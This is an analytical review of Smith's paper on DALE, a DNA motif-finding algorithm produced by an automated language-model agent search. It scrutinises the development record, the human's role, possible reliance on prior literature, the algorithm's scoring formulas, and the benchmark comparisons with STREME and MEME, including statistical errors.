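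Some of these are compatible. The diagnostics could have alerted the agent to the excessive widths, and the search over motif lengths could then have raised the score. But the order of events differs between the development table and the discussion of feedback. In the table, the agent gets its diagnostics back only after the score has reached 0.709, and the next rise, to 0.794, is attributed to them. In the discussion, the agent already has them before either gain.

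Even a consistent record wouldn't show how much each change helped, because Smith added the changes cumulatively in a single search while the algorithm was also changing. A later change could look useless because an earlier one had already produced the easy gains, or look powerful because it came just before an improvement that would have happened anyway. Smith concedes in the first version that claims about single mechanisms need controlled experiments.

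Even so, the same version treats the deletion of the diagnostics as the study's clearest ablation (an ablation removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes). Smith compares 1,588 runs without the diagnostics to the first 11 with them, and concludes that detailed feedback is essential. This isn't a useful ablation, because the 11 later runs also had real data, a new score and a new prompt. A fair test would have restored only the diagnostics. Smith's later controlled comparison of detailed and overall scores gave mixed results.

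In the second version, Smith still cites the stall at 0.664 as what happens with no feedback. But according to the first version, the agent did have feedback in Phase 1. It received the overall score but no diagnostics.

Fully separating the effects of five changes would mean testing all 32 combinations. Phase 2 used 97.9 million tokens per search, so one search per combination would take about 3.1 billion tokens. Each combination would also need more than one search, because two searches with identical settings can end at quite different scores. Smith's early estimate that a proper test would take billions of tokens was therefore realistic.

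### What the human did and what the agents did

The agents worked alone in the sense that Smith scheduled the runs to start automatically. They supplied the hypotheses, predictions and candidate programs. Nobody told them to count words, search over motif lengths or use any particular method for refining a motif.

Smith did nearly everything outside that loop, including choosing the problem, the data, the measure of success and the rival program, writing the prompts, and pausing the search when it stalled. The five changes in the overhaul were also Smith's. In the first version, Smith presents this involvement as a feature of the system, because a person can watch the diagnostics and redirect the search while it runs.

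If the gap between the phases came entirely from the infrastructure, as Smith maintains, then the person who rebuilt the infrastructure deserves most of the credit for the recovery, which is in tension with the idea of an automated scientist. The agent was good at improving a program against a sound test, but a human discovered that the test was unsound and that a script was deleting the results. A working scientist would expect to handle problems like these. Human intervention also mattered in the protein task, where the largest jump followed Smith's decision to add other models' predictions to the data.

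### Did the search have access to the motif literature?

Smith writes in both versions that the process created DALE from scratch, and Techno-Science repeated the phrase. In the first version, Smith adds that the system "independently arrived at" two established techniques: counting short words and refining a motif by expectation-maximization, the statistical method behind MEME. The search almost certainly had access to the motif literature through the language model, which makes this result less remarkable than it would be otherwise.

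The model card *GLM-4.7*, the public page that accompanies the model, refers readers to the technical report on an earlier model of the same family. That report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), lists webpages, books, papers and code repositories among the training data. The developers also gave extra weight to GitHub source code and to webpages about coding, mathematics and science. Both techniques would very probably have appeared many times in such a collection, because MEME dates from 1994, its method appears in textbooks and lecture notes, and several motif finders have public source code. This doesn't prove that any particular paper on motif finding was in the data.

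The sandbox doesn't affect this, because it restricts the program and not the agent that writes it. The agent could even have typed known motifs into the code as starting points. There is no sign of this in DALE, which takes its starting words from the input sequences, but the agent could still have benefited from knowing how other people find motifs.

The diagnostics also helped the agent. Whenever the lengths differed by more than two letters, they included the length of the motif found for that TF by STREME, a respected tool from the literature and the program DALE was meant to beat. For SP1, the agent in effect learned that STREME's motif had 7 letters rather than 17. This is a legitimate way to develop software, but it means the agent wasn't working in isolation, because it received a competitor's results as hints.

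The agents in the later controlled test also had web search, and Smith discloses in the second version that they used it to look up known motifs and standard algorithms. This doesn't establish what the agents did during the search for DALE. In the first version, though, Smith likens the agent to a junior researcher who can "consult the literature", and the seven-field plan had to include a reference to earlier work, which could mean published work or the agent's own experiments. To support a claim of independent discovery, Smith would have needed to turn off web access during the search and use a problem whose known solutions appeared after the model's training data ended.

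## DALE: how the motif-finding algorithm works

DALE stands for Dual-seed Algorithm for Latent Enumeration. It takes a set of DNA sequences that a TF bound and returns up to five PWMs, best first. It counts short words in the sequences, turns the most promising words into rough matrices, refines the matrices and ranks the results. Smith sets out the five stages and their formulas in the first version of the paper.

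### Background frequencies and word counts

DALE first counts how often each letter occurs in the input to get the background frequencies that the PWM scoring formula divides by. Suppose G makes up 30% of the input and A makes up 20%. A position where the motif has G with probability 0.85 then adds log₂(0.85/0.30) = 1.5 to the score of a matching sequence, while a position with the same probability of A adds log₂(0.85/0.20) = 2.1. A match to the rarer letter adds more because it is less likely to occur by chance.

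The second stage counts words, which biologists call *k*-mers. The motif's length is unknown, so DALE repeats the count at widths of 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 17 letters. For each distinct word, it records how many times the word occurs and how many sequences contain it. A seven-letter motif has to fit into a width of eight. The 19-letter CTCF motif is longer than any of these widths, so DALE can return only part of it.

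The significance of a word's count depends on the word's width. Two hundred sequences of 100 letters contain 19,000 six-letter stretches but only 4,096 possible six-letter words, so a typical word occurs four or five times by chance. At width 17, there are 16,800 stretches and about 17 billion possible words, so in random DNA almost every word would occur once or not at all. A 17-letter word that occurs ten times is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it may come from repetitive DNA, because real binding sites for one TF usually differ in at least a few letters.

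### Two rules for choosing seeds

DALE chooses six words as seeds at each width, for 36 in all. The first four have the highest total counts. Smith calls them enriched seeds, although the rule doesn't compare their counts with anything.

The other two are consistent seeds. DALE ranks words for these places by

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{n_{\text{seq}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{total}} + 1}}$$

where $n_{\text{seq}}$ is the number of sequences containing the word and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of occurrences. A word found 40 times in 40 sequences scores 40/√41 ≈ 6.2. One found 300 times in 60 sequences scores 60/√301 ≈ 3.5. The second word comes first by total count and the first word comes first by consistency.

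Smith describes the consistency rule as a way to pick up words that are individually rare but occur in many sequences. In effect, though, the formula only penalizes repetition within a sequence. If a word occurs once in each of $n$ sequences, its consistency is about √*n*, so the two rules rank such words in the same order. They disagree only when a word occurs several times in the same sequence. With $c$ copies per sequence, the score falls to about √(*n*/*c*), so the word with five copies in each of 60 sequences scores about as much as a word with one copy in each of 13.

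DALE also keeps the seeds different from each other, as measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two words of equal length have different letters. At width 12, two enriched seeds must differ in at least four positions and two consistent seeds in at least six. This removes near-copies but not shifted copies. For example, TGACGTCA and GACGTCAT are the same pattern shifted by one letter, but they differ in all eight positions, so both could become seeds and lead to nearly the same motif.

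### Refinement by expectation-maximization

DALE converts each seed into a starting matrix that gives the seed's letter a probability of about 0.76 at each position and every other letter about 0.08.

To improve that matrix, a program needs to line up the binding sites from every sequence and count the letters at each position, but it needs an accurate matrix to find those sites. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a rough matrix and alternates between locating the sites with the current matrix and updating the matrix from those sites.

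The expectation step, or E-step, estimates the location of the site. DALE scores every possible starting position in a sequence and uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$z_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score at position $i$, using natural logarithms. As an example, take the seed TGA, which is shorter than any that DALE uses, and a background frequency of 0.25 for every letter. Each matching letter multiplies the odds by 0.76/0.25 = 3.04, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.08/0.25 = 0.32. The sequence TGATGC has four possible sites:

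| Start | Letters | Matches to TGA | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TGA | 3 | 28.09 | 0.903 |
| 2 | GAT | 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 | ATG | 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 4 | TGC | 2 | 2.96 | 0.095 |

The maximization step, or M-step, builds a new matrix from all the possible sites, weighted by these probabilities. In the third column, this sequence adds 0.903 to the count for A and 0.095 to the count for C. DALE does the same for every other sequence and adds a pseudocount of 0.5, a small artificial count. If each letter gets 0.5, which is the usual practice, the new probability of letter $b$ at position $j$ is

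$$p_j(b) = \frac{c_j(b) + 0.5}{N + 2}$$

where $c_j(b)$ is the weighted count and $N$ is the number of sequences. With 200 sequences, a letter that never appears at a position still gets a probability of about 0.0025. Without the pseudocount it would get zero, and a single unexpected letter would then rule out a site for the rest of the search.

DALE repeats the two steps for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if every probability in the matrix changes by less than 0.0001. EM only improves on its starting point and can converge to a mediocre solution near it, so the choice of seeds matters.

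A weakness of the E-step is that every sequence contributes exactly one site, even if it has none, because the probabilities in each sequence add up to 1. For example, the best candidate for TGA in CCACCC is CCA, which matches only in the last letter and has odds of 0.31. The other three candidates have even lower odds, so CCA gets a probability of 0.76 and influences the new matrix almost as much as the perfect match did.

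MEME has a mode that avoids this by allowing zero or one site per sequence, and Smith used it in the benchmark. If the model assumes that half of the sequences contain a site, TGA in the first sequence has a probability of 0.80, and CCA in the second has only 0.07. Some ChIP-seq peaks lack the motif, so DALE's matrices are probably a little more blurred than they need to be.

### Ranking by information content

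After refinement, DALE has six matrices at each width. It ranks them by information content (IC), which measures how far the letter probabilities in a column depart from the background:

$$IC_j = \sum_{b} p_j(b)\,\log_2\frac{p_j(b)}{q(b)}$$

For a column with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 and a background of 0.25,

$$IC = 0.7\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.25} + 3 \times 0.1\log_2\frac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 1.04 - 0.40 = 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

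A column that always has the same letter carries 2 bits against this background, and one that matches the background carries none. DALE counts a column as informative if it carries at least 0.1 bits, and the number of informative columns is the motif's effective width. A padding column with estimated letter probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 carries about 0.015 bits, so DALE doesn't count it.

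The main part of the ranking score combines the total IC with the average per informative position:

$$\text{base} = 0.7 \times IC_{\text{total}} + 0.3 \times \frac{IC_{\text{total}}}{w_{\text{eff}}}$$

A motif with a total of 12 bits and an effective width of 8 has an average of 1.5 bits, which gives 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 8.85. DALE then raises or lowers this by up to 20%:

$$\text{score} = \text{base} \times (1 + 0.2B), \qquad B = z\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^{0.3}$$

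It limits $B$ to the range from −1 to 1. $w$ is the full width, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the motif's total IC exceeds the mean of the six candidates at that width. If the example motif has a full width of 10 and a $z$ of 0.5, its final score is 8.85 × 1.1 ≈ 9.7.

Total IC accounts for 8.4 of the 8.85 points. Average IC can't exceed 2 bits against an even background, so it never adds more than 0.6. Every further informative position raises the total, so the score strongly favours long motifs. This is surprising, given how much effort DALE's search spent on excessive widths. Smith says that DALE penalizes padding, but the score hardly penalizes it.

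The penalty comes in the last step. DALE takes the two best motifs from each width, up to 12 in all, and gives each a second rating for efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{IC_{\text{total}}}{w_{\text{eff}}} \times \left(1 - r^{1.5}\right)$$

Smith calls $r$ the padding ratio, presumably the share of positions that are uninformative. Two of the example motif's ten positions are uninformative, so its efficiency is 1.5 × (1 − 0.2^1.5) ≈ 1.37.

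DALE combines the two ratings by Pareto dominance. One motif dominates another if it is better on both. Motifs that no other motif dominates form the first group, those dominated only by members of the first group form the second, and so on. Within a group, the higher score comes first. Here are four invented candidates, all with $z$ = 0, so that the score equals the base:

| Motif | Width | Effective width | Total IC | Score | Efficiency | Group |
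|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 12.0 | 8.85 | 1.37 | 1 |
| B | 17 | 15 | 15.0 | 10.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 10.0 | 7.30 | 0.93 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 9.6 | 7.20 | 1.60 | 1 |

Ranking by score alone would give the order B, A, C, D. Pareto ranking gives B, A, D, C, because A and B both dominate C, and nothing dominates the short, compact D.

B stays on top because it has the highest score. The highest-scoring motif can't be dominated, so it is always in the first group, where ties go to the highest score. The Pareto step can therefore change which motifs come second to fifth, but never which one comes first. In the first version's benchmark, Smith evaluated only each program's top-ranked motif. If the code follows the description, neither Pareto ranking nor the efficiency rating, with its penalty on padding, affected DALE's AUROC in that benchmark.

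### How MEME, STREME and HOMER do the same job

The older programs go through similar stages. The clearest difference is in how they decide that a pattern is worth reporting.

MEME's method is the closest to DALE's. *STEME* (Reid and Wernisch, 2014) describes EM as the core of MEME and many other motif finders. MEME tries words from the input as starting points, refines the promising ones by EM, and judges a finished motif by its E-value, the number of equally good motifs expected in random sequences of the same size. This takes a lot of computation, so MEME is slow on large sets.

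STREME counts words and compares the counts with controls. Users can supply the control sequences, and otherwise STREME makes them by shuffling the input, so it needs no more data than DALE does. According to the MEME Suite's *STREME Tutorial*, the program works in five steps, which it repeats for each new motif:

1. It stores the bound and control sequences in a suffix tree, a data structure that makes it quick to look up any word.
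2. It tests every word up to the maximum width for enrichment, meaning that the word occurs in more of the bound sequences than the controls would suggest.
3. It turns the best words into matrices and refines them. In each round it finds the best site in every sequence, chooses the score threshold that best separates bound sequences from controls, and rebuilds the matrix from the bound sequences above the threshold.
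4. It tests the finished motif on sequences that it set aside at the start, 10% of the total by default.
5. It erases the motif's sites by replacing them with the letter N, so that the next round finds something else.

The second step usually uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split between bound sequences and controls at least as uneven as the one observed if the word had no connection with binding. Suppose the seeding example has 200 bound sequences and 200 controls. The word found in 40 bound sequences occurs in 10 controls, which gives a probability of about 3 in a million. The word found 300 times in 60 bound sequences occurs in 55 controls, which gives a probability of about 0.33, so STREME would discard it, while DALE would make it an enriched seed.

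During refinement, STREME also leaves a bound sequence out of the new matrix if its best site falls below the threshold, whereas DALE adds a full site from every sequence.

HOMER stands for Hypergeometric Optimization of Motif EnRichment. University of Florida Research Computing's *HOMER* page describes it as well suited to motifs of 8 to 20 letters in large sets of genomic data. HOMER compares the bound sequences with background sequences, usually regions of the genome with a similar share of G and C. It searches for words that occur in unusually many of the bound sequences, then adjusts the matrix and its threshold to make the difference between the two sets as large as possible. Its hypergeometric test is essentially a one-sided Fisher's exact test, so HOMER and STREME look for the same kind of evidence.

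| Program | Starting points | Refinement | Basis for ranking | Control sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | Words from the input | EM | E-value | None in the mode Smith used |
| STREME | Words enriched against controls | Best site per sequence, above a threshold | Enrichment in held-out sequences | Shuffled input or the user's own |
| HOMER | Words enriched against background | Adjustment of matrix and threshold | Enrichment | Background regions |
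| DALE | Frequent and consistent words | EM | Information content | None |

### A discriminative score with no controls

Smith calls DALE's ranking score discriminative, which in motif finding normally means that a score measures how well a motif separates bound sequences from controls. But DALE's score is calculated entirely from information content, and the algorithm as described uses no control sequences. A high score means that the motif is long and has strong letter preferences, but the motif may be no more common in bound DNA than elsewhere.

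Repetitive DNA is the obvious risk. The human genome contains many long runs of A, and a run of 20 contains 11 overlapping copies of the ten-letter word made only of As. If 30 of the 200 sequences have such a run, the word occurs at least 330 times and ranks first by total count. Its consistency is only 30/√331 ≈ 1.6, so the consistency rule would reject it, but that rule fills only two of the six places.

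If the seed survives, the ranking gives little protection against it. A 17-letter matrix with A at a probability of 0.73 in every position carries about 0.73 bits per position and has a base score of 8.9, slightly above that of the example motif, which has 12 bits in eight positions. Every sequence contributes a site, so whether a real run of As would reach 0.73 depends on how many sequences have A-rich stretches.

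Shuffled controls remove some of the repeat's advantage, because an A-rich sequence stays A-rich after shuffling, but not all of it, because shuffling also breaks up long runs. By default, STREME preserves the counts of all three-letter words when it shuffles DNA, and it models the background with the same three-letter statistics. The MEME Suite tutorial recommends preserving longer words to avoid uninteresting motifs from features such as CpG islands, stretches of DNA where C followed by G is unusually common. DALE's background consists of single-letter frequencies, which can't represent how often one letter follows another. The MEME Suite also includes a program called dust, which masks repetitive stretches before the search starts. Smith describes no such step in DALE. Neither masking nor shuffled controls would exclude a neighbouring TF's motif, because it really is enriched in the bound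 sequences.

The best evidence on whether to rank motifs by information content comes from *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking* (Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues, 2025). They ran ten motif-finding tools on data from five kinds of experiment and tested the resulting matrices on each kind. Information content was unrelated to performance across experiments, and many motifs with low information content described a TF's binding well. Length had a weak positive correlation with performance on genomic DNA (0.05 to 0.2) and none on synthetic DNA. DALE's preference for long motifs might therefore improve its results slightly in a test on genomic sequences without making the motifs better match the sequences the TF binds.

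These results probably overstate how reliable information content is for DALE. Before the comparison, Vorontsov and colleagues had removed about 5,500 of the 164,570 matrices (3%) because they resembled known artifacts such as simple repeats. DALE has to rank its candidates without that filter. Ranking also matters because tools do not always put their best motif first. Across all tools, the first motif was the best of the first three in only about 75% of runs, whereas for Dimont and ChIPMunk the first motif was relevant in 90 to 95%.

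Dimont, which adjusts its matrices directly to separate bound sequences from unbound ones, also supplied nearly half of the best motifs in that comparison. This result favours discriminative methods, as does an older criticism of traditional tools. Yao, MacQuarrie and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminative motif analysis of high-throughput dataset*, wrote that these tools commonly predict motifs that are statistically significant against a naive background but biologically doubtful.

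But Vorontsov and colleagues found that MEME produced better motifs than STREME, even though only STREME tests against controls. Reid and Wernisch's program STEME, an EM method modelled on MEME, performed about as well as two discriminative tools on 13 mouse stem cell datasets. It also found long motifs with loose letter preferences that both tools missed. A fixed word is a poor starting point for such a motif, because few of the motif's sites share the same letters. DALE also starts from fixed words, so it may share this weakness of the discriminative tools without the protection they get from controls.

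Controls influenced DALE indirectly, because the validation script used during the search kept the programs that best separated bound sequences from shuffled ones on 15 TFs. Constants such as 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 passed that selection, so a formula that regularly ranked repeats first would probably have been rejected. DALE's lead over STREME in the first version's benchmark also suggests that repeats are not a persistent problem. But when DALE runs on a new TF, it cannot check whether its top motif is just as common in unbound DNA.

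### How much of DALE is new?

In the first version, Smith calls word counting and EM well established and presents dual seeding and Pareto ranking as new. Elsewhere in that version, Smith also presents scoring by effective width as new and describes all three as "strategies not found in any existing tool".

Smith is right that the parts are established, and combining them is an old idea too. GADEM, a motif finder from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), builds starting matrices from pairs of short words and refines them by EM. In the updated version, users can supply their own starting matrix, which makes the analysis at least ten times faster, according to NIEHS's page *A Genetic Algorithm Guided Formation of Spaced Dyads*.

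The consistent seeds in dual seeding rely on an older idea, which is to count the sequences that contain a word and give little or no credit for extra copies. DREME, the 2011 predecessor of STREME, worked this way. According to the *Review of Different Sequence Motif Finding Algorithms*, DREME applies Fisher's exact test to words of three to eight letters in an input set and a background set, and uses the 100 most significant words as seeds. The counts in that test are numbers of sequences. *CpGmotifs*, a tool that uses DREME to study chemical marks on DNA, reads from DREME's output how many sequences carry each motif and how many don't. STREME also starts from words that occur in unusually many sequences.

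The remaining two elements, the square-root formula and the decision to combine two lists, do not appear in the descriptions of MEME, STREME, DREME or HOMER, so Smith may well be right that this exact combination is new. The novelty is modest, though, because one list uses the simplest possible count and the other approximates what DREME did in 2011, but without the comparison to controls.

The claim about Pareto ranking is wrong as a general statement. Mehmet Kaya's MOGAMOD, a motif finder published in 2009, searches for motifs that no other candidate dominates on three objectives: length, similarity among the sites, and the number of sequences that contain the motif. DALE uses different objectives and applies Pareto dominance only at the end, to at most 12 finished candidates. This use of Pareto dominance is new, but it can't affect the top result.

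Scoring by effective width is harder to judge, because it amounts to ignoring columns with almost no information and dividing by the number of columns left. Vorontsov and colleagues cite earlier work on optimizing the length of a finished motif, so the problem was already known, even if the formula was new.

The first version doesn't test whether the new parts make DALE better. Smith could run DALE with six enriched seeds per width instead of four enriched and two consistent ones, and compare the AUROC on the same 132 TFs. At 0.3 seconds per TF, the test would take less than a minute.

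## How DALE compares with STREME and MEME

In the first version of the paper, Smith compares DALE with STREME and MEME on the 132 ENCODE datasets. Each program looks for motifs of 6 to 17 letters in the central 100 letters of about 200 bound sequences per TF. Smith takes the motif that the program ranks first and uses it to score the full 500-letter sequences and the controls, with the same scoring code for every program. For this test, Smith translated DALE from Python into C, and also included an earlier prototype of DALE. The mean AUROCs were:

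| Controls | TFs | DALE | Prototype | MEME | STREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled negatives | 132 | 0.842 | 0.843 | – | 0.803 |
| Genomic negatives | 53 | 0.891 | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.863 |
| Genomic negatives | 132 | 0.896 | 0.856 | – | – |

With shuffled negatives, DALE makes about a fifth fewer ranking errors than STREME. It wins on 88 transcription factors (TFs) and loses on 44, though another passage lists 89 wins. With genomic negatives, it wins on 35 TFs and loses on 16.

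Smith tested both results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the TFs by the size of the difference between the two programs and checks whether one program has more than its share of the high ranks. The p-values were 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.0007. A sign test, which considers only which program did better on each TF, gives about 0.0002 and 0.01. DALE's lead over STREME in this benchmark is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

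The gaps in the last row are odd. STREME took 4.4 seconds per TF with genomic negatives, so running it on the other 79 TFs would have taken less than six minutes.

### The lead over MEME

DALE's lead over MEME is only 0.010, on 53 TFs, and Smith gives no p-value or win count for it. A rough estimate is possible from the comparison with STREME on the same TFs. There the effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) was 0.42, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.067. If DALE and MEME differ by similar amounts from one TF to the next, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.067/√53, or about 0.009. A lead of 0.010 is hardly larger than that, so DALE and MEME are effectively tied. (In the second version, Smith rescored DALE at about 0.868 under a different rule, but MEME's 0.881 comes from the original rule, so the two numbers don't put MEME ahead.)

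This matters because MEME may perform better than STREME on datasets this small. Bailey (2021) introduced STREME and compared it with several other programs, including MEME. On samples of 10 to 1,000 sequences, MEME found the right motif more often than STREME did, although elsewhere in the paper Bailey limits this advantage to samples of fewer than 100. The MEME Suite recommends STREME for 50 sequences or more, so Smith had good reason to make it the main comparison. But Vorontsov and colleagues also rated MEME's motifs above STREME's in their much larger benchmark. Techno-Science reported only the comparison with STREME.

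The settings may also have slightly lowered MEME's performance. Bailey ran MEME with a background model that accounts for the two preceding letters, and reports that this level of detail gave nearly the best results for every program tested with it. The settings Smith lists for MEME don't include that option.

### Speed and memory

DALE's advantage in speed is much clearer. With shuffled negatives, DALE took 0.30 seconds per TF, while STREME took 3.26 seconds, about 11 times as long. With genomic negatives, DALE took 0.3 seconds, STREME 4.4 and MEME about 90. DALE's memory use peaked at 10 MB, compared with about 113 MB for STREME.

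Smith reasonably attributes the speedup to the algorithm, because all the programs were compiled with the same optimization settings and ran on the same machine. But DALE is faster partly because, unlike STREME, it makes only one pass, uses no controls and doesn't estimate whether its motifs are statistically significant.

An earlier program, ProSampler, was also much faster than STREME, by about 100 times in Bailey's tests. It did about as well as STREME under a lax standard for a correct motif, but under a stricter one it succeeded on 20% of datasets, compared with 45% for STREME. Smith describes ProSampler in the first version but doesn't include it in the benchmark.

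Few biologists would notice the difference between 0.3 and 3 seconds for one TF with 200 sequences. Speed matters more for full ChIP-seq datasets, which typically contain many thousands of sequences, but the benchmark includes no datasets of that size.

### The 15 TFs that DALE had already seen

The 15 TFs that the validation script used during the search are also in both test sets. DALE could therefore have an advantage on them that it would not have on new TFs. In the second version, Smith addresses this by removing the 15 and calculating DALE's lead over STREME again. The last column below follows by subtraction:

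| Controls | All TFs | Without the 15 | The 15 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled negatives | +0.039 (88 to 44) | +0.040 (79 to 38) | about +0.03 (9 to 6) |
| Genomic negatives | +0.028 (35 to 16) | +0.023 (26 to 12) | about +0.04 (9 to 4) |

With shuffled negatives, whether a TF was used in the search makes no real difference. With genomic negatives, DALE still leads on the 38 TFs that weren't in the search, but its lead is nearly twice as large on the 15 that were.

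Smith's account of how the 15 TFs were chosen is inconsistent. In the second version, Smith calls them DALE's weakest cases, which would make the overlap harmless or even a disadvantage for DALE, but also says that DALE led on five of them. The subtraction suggests that DALE leads on about nine. Most of the 15 may have been weak when Smith chose them and become wins because the search improved DALE's results on them, but in that case a final test should leave them out.

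The p-values that Smith reports for the reduced sets can't be right. They are below 10⁻²⁰ for the 117 TFs with shuffled negatives and about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 38 with genomic negatives. These are far smaller than those for the full sets, even though the reduced sets have fewer TFs and similar or smaller margins.

They do match what the Wilcoxon test gives when one program wins every single case. For $n$ TFs, the usual approximation is then

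$$z = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}}$$

With $n$ = 117, $z$ is 9.4 and the p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. With $n$ = 38, $z$ is 5.4 and the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. But DALE lost on 38 of the 117 TFs and 12 of the 38. Even in the most favourable case, where every loss was smaller than every win, the same approximation would give about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. One simple mistake that would produce the printed values is running the test on the absolute differences, which counts every loss as a win.

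A sign test on the win counts gives p-values of about 0.0002 for the 117 TFs and 0.03 for the 38. DALE's lead over STREME therefore remains without the 15 TFs, but the evidence with genomic negatives is modest.

Removing the 15 TFs also doesn't make the test on the rest fully independent. The remaining TFs come from the same cell line and the same kind of experiment, and the search tuned DALE to the measure used in the tests and to the kind of controls used in the larger one. TFs often bind close together, so some stretches of DNA may appear in the datasets of several TFs, including those used in the search.

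### Scoring a motif on the sequences it came from

Smith does not describe using separate sequences to find a motif and to score it. Each program builds its matrix from the middle of the bound sequences, and the benchmark then scores the matrix on those same sequences. Some of the patterns the matrix captures will be chance features of those 200 sequences that would not occur in other sequences bound by the same TF. The controls did not influence the matrix in this way.

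All the programs benefit from this, but perhaps not equally. A program that chooses longer motifs can fit chance patterns more closely, because a matrix has three free probabilities to fit at each position, or 51 for a 17-letter motif and 18 for a six-letter one. STREME also builds its motif from only 90% of the sequences by default, whereas DALE uses all of them.

For ChIP-seq data, Vorontsov and colleagues avoided the problem by running the programs on peaks from odd-numbered chromosomes and testing the resulting motifs on peaks from even-numbered ones. Smith could do something similar with almost no extra work by finding each motif in half of the sequences and scoring it on the other half, although with only 100 sequences per TF, the results would be noisier.

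### Do the motifs match known ones?

Smith also compared the motifs with the 2,633 in JASPAR, using Tomtom, a program that measures the similarity between motifs. The results cover 119 TFs:

| Measure | DALE | STREME |
|---|---|---|
| Any match in JASPAR | 94% | 87% |
| Match with E-value below 0.05 | 78% | 74% |
| Match with E-value below 0.001 | 46% | 43% |
| Moderate match among the top five motifs | 100% | 100% |
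| Strict match for the top motif | 50% | 62% |

A smaller E-value means a better match. DALE is slightly ahead on the first three measures. In the first version's direct comparison of E-values, DALE has the better one for 52 TFs and STREME for 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two rates of 100% look impossible next to the first row. If 6% of TFs have no match at all for DALE, and 13% have none for STREME, neither program can have a moderate match for every TF. The 100% probably leaves out the TFs without a match, in which case it means only that the existing matches pass a loose threshold. (The numbers could also be reconciled if the first row counted only each program's top motif, but Smith uses it to argue that DALE matches more TFs overall.)

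Similar selection may affect the first row. DALE has a match for 112 TFs and STREME for 104, and the head-to-head comparison covers 97. If those 97 are the TFs where both programs have a match, then only DALE has a match for 15 others, and only STREME for 7. Together these make up all 119 TFs, so at least one program found a match for every TF. That would be a coincidence if the 119 had not been selected, so the 13 TFs missing from the full set of 132 may be the ones where neither program found a match. If so, DALE's match rate over all 132 would be 85% and STREME's 79%. The split of 15 to 7 is also weak evidence that the programs differ (sign test, p ≈ 0.13).

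"Any match" is a generous standard because the match can be to any TF's motif. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026), which compares MEME with an evolutionary motif finder, warns that the intended motif can appear deep in a long list of matches to a generic motif. It therefore also reports a stricter rate, which counts a success only if the target is among a motif's five closest matches. It adds that when a program returns several near-copies of one motif, each copy is another chance at a match.

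Bailey's test was stricter in a more important way. For each of 40 TFs in K562 cells, it used a single reference motif for that TF or, if there was none, for a member of its family. The reference motifs came from SELEX, a laboratory method that picks out the DNA a protein binds from a large pool of random sequences, so they didn't depend on ChIP-seq data. STREME's best motif out of five closely matched the reference for 82.5% of the datasets (a Tomtom p-value of 10⁻⁵ or less), and MEME and HOMER each reached at least 70%. Bailey developed STREME and so had an interest in the outcome, but his test measures whether a program finds the right motif, and Smith's table doesn't show how often DALE does.

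### Why STREME does better on strict matches

The strict measure considers only the top motif, the one that produced the AUROC. This motif must match the catalogued motif with a q-value (a p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons) below 0.001 and overlap it by at least 70%. STREME's top motif passes for 62% of TFs and DALE's for 50%, a difference of about 14 TFs.

Smith calls this an artifact of motif width. In Smith's view, DALE's narrower motifs are just as correct, but STREME's tend to be wider, so they cover more of the catalogued motif and pass the overlap rule more often.

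This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the first version. DALE's ranking formula strongly favours long motifs, and during the search the agent's program selected a much longer motif for SP1 than STREME did. The final program may behave differently from the one in that example. A table of the motif lengths in the benchmark would settle the question, as would separate results for the two parts of the strict rule. If DALE caught up with STREME once the overlap requirement was dropped, the width explanation would be right.

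Smith also uses width to explain where DALE loses. Smith set DALE and STREME to the same width range, yet attributes STREME's wins to a default range that captures wider patterns.

The other explanation is that DALE gains some of its AUROC from features of the bound sequences other than the TF's own motif, such as a neighbouring TF's motif, a repeat, or a general property of the regions where TFs bind. None of these would give a strict match to the right motif.

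The largest gains are consistent with this. DALE beats STREME by 0.31 on AGO1 and 0.26 on BRF1, and neither is a typical TF with a motif of its own. AGO1 is best known for binding small RNAs. BRF1 belongs to a protein complex that helps transcribe transfer RNA genes, and other proteins guide the complex to those genes. Because transfer RNA genes resemble one another, a motif finder can do very well on BRF1 by describing the genes. That pattern would be real and perhaps useful, but it wouldn't be BRF1's binding preference. DALE isn't consistently better in such cases, since it scores 0.11 below STREME on BDP1, which belongs to the same complex.

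Together, AGO1 and BRF1 contribute only about 0.004 of the 0.039 lead. The third large gain, 0.23, is on RXRA, which does have a well-known motif.

DALE and the prototype score almost the same with shuffled negatives, at 0.842 and 0.843. With genomic negatives on the same 132 TFs, DALE rises to 0.896 but the prototype only to 0.856. Smith takes this as confirmation that DALE is a substantial improvement on realistic DNA. But a better description of the TF's motif should improve the scores with both kinds of negatives. Only the genomic negatives differ from the bound sequences in overall composition, so DALE may be better than the prototype mainly at recognising the composition of bound regions. The scoring rule for the genomic test accounts for how often one letter follows another, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

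Composition is a poor explanation for DALE's lead over STREME, because the lead is at least as large with shuffled negatives. The lead may come partly from a difference in the controls. Smith describes shuffling that preserves letter pairs as the standard for STREME and MEME, but STREME's default preserves three-letter words. If certain three-letter words are overrepresented in bound regions, a motif that matches them gets a higher AUROC in Smith's test, whereas STREME treats the same excess as background.

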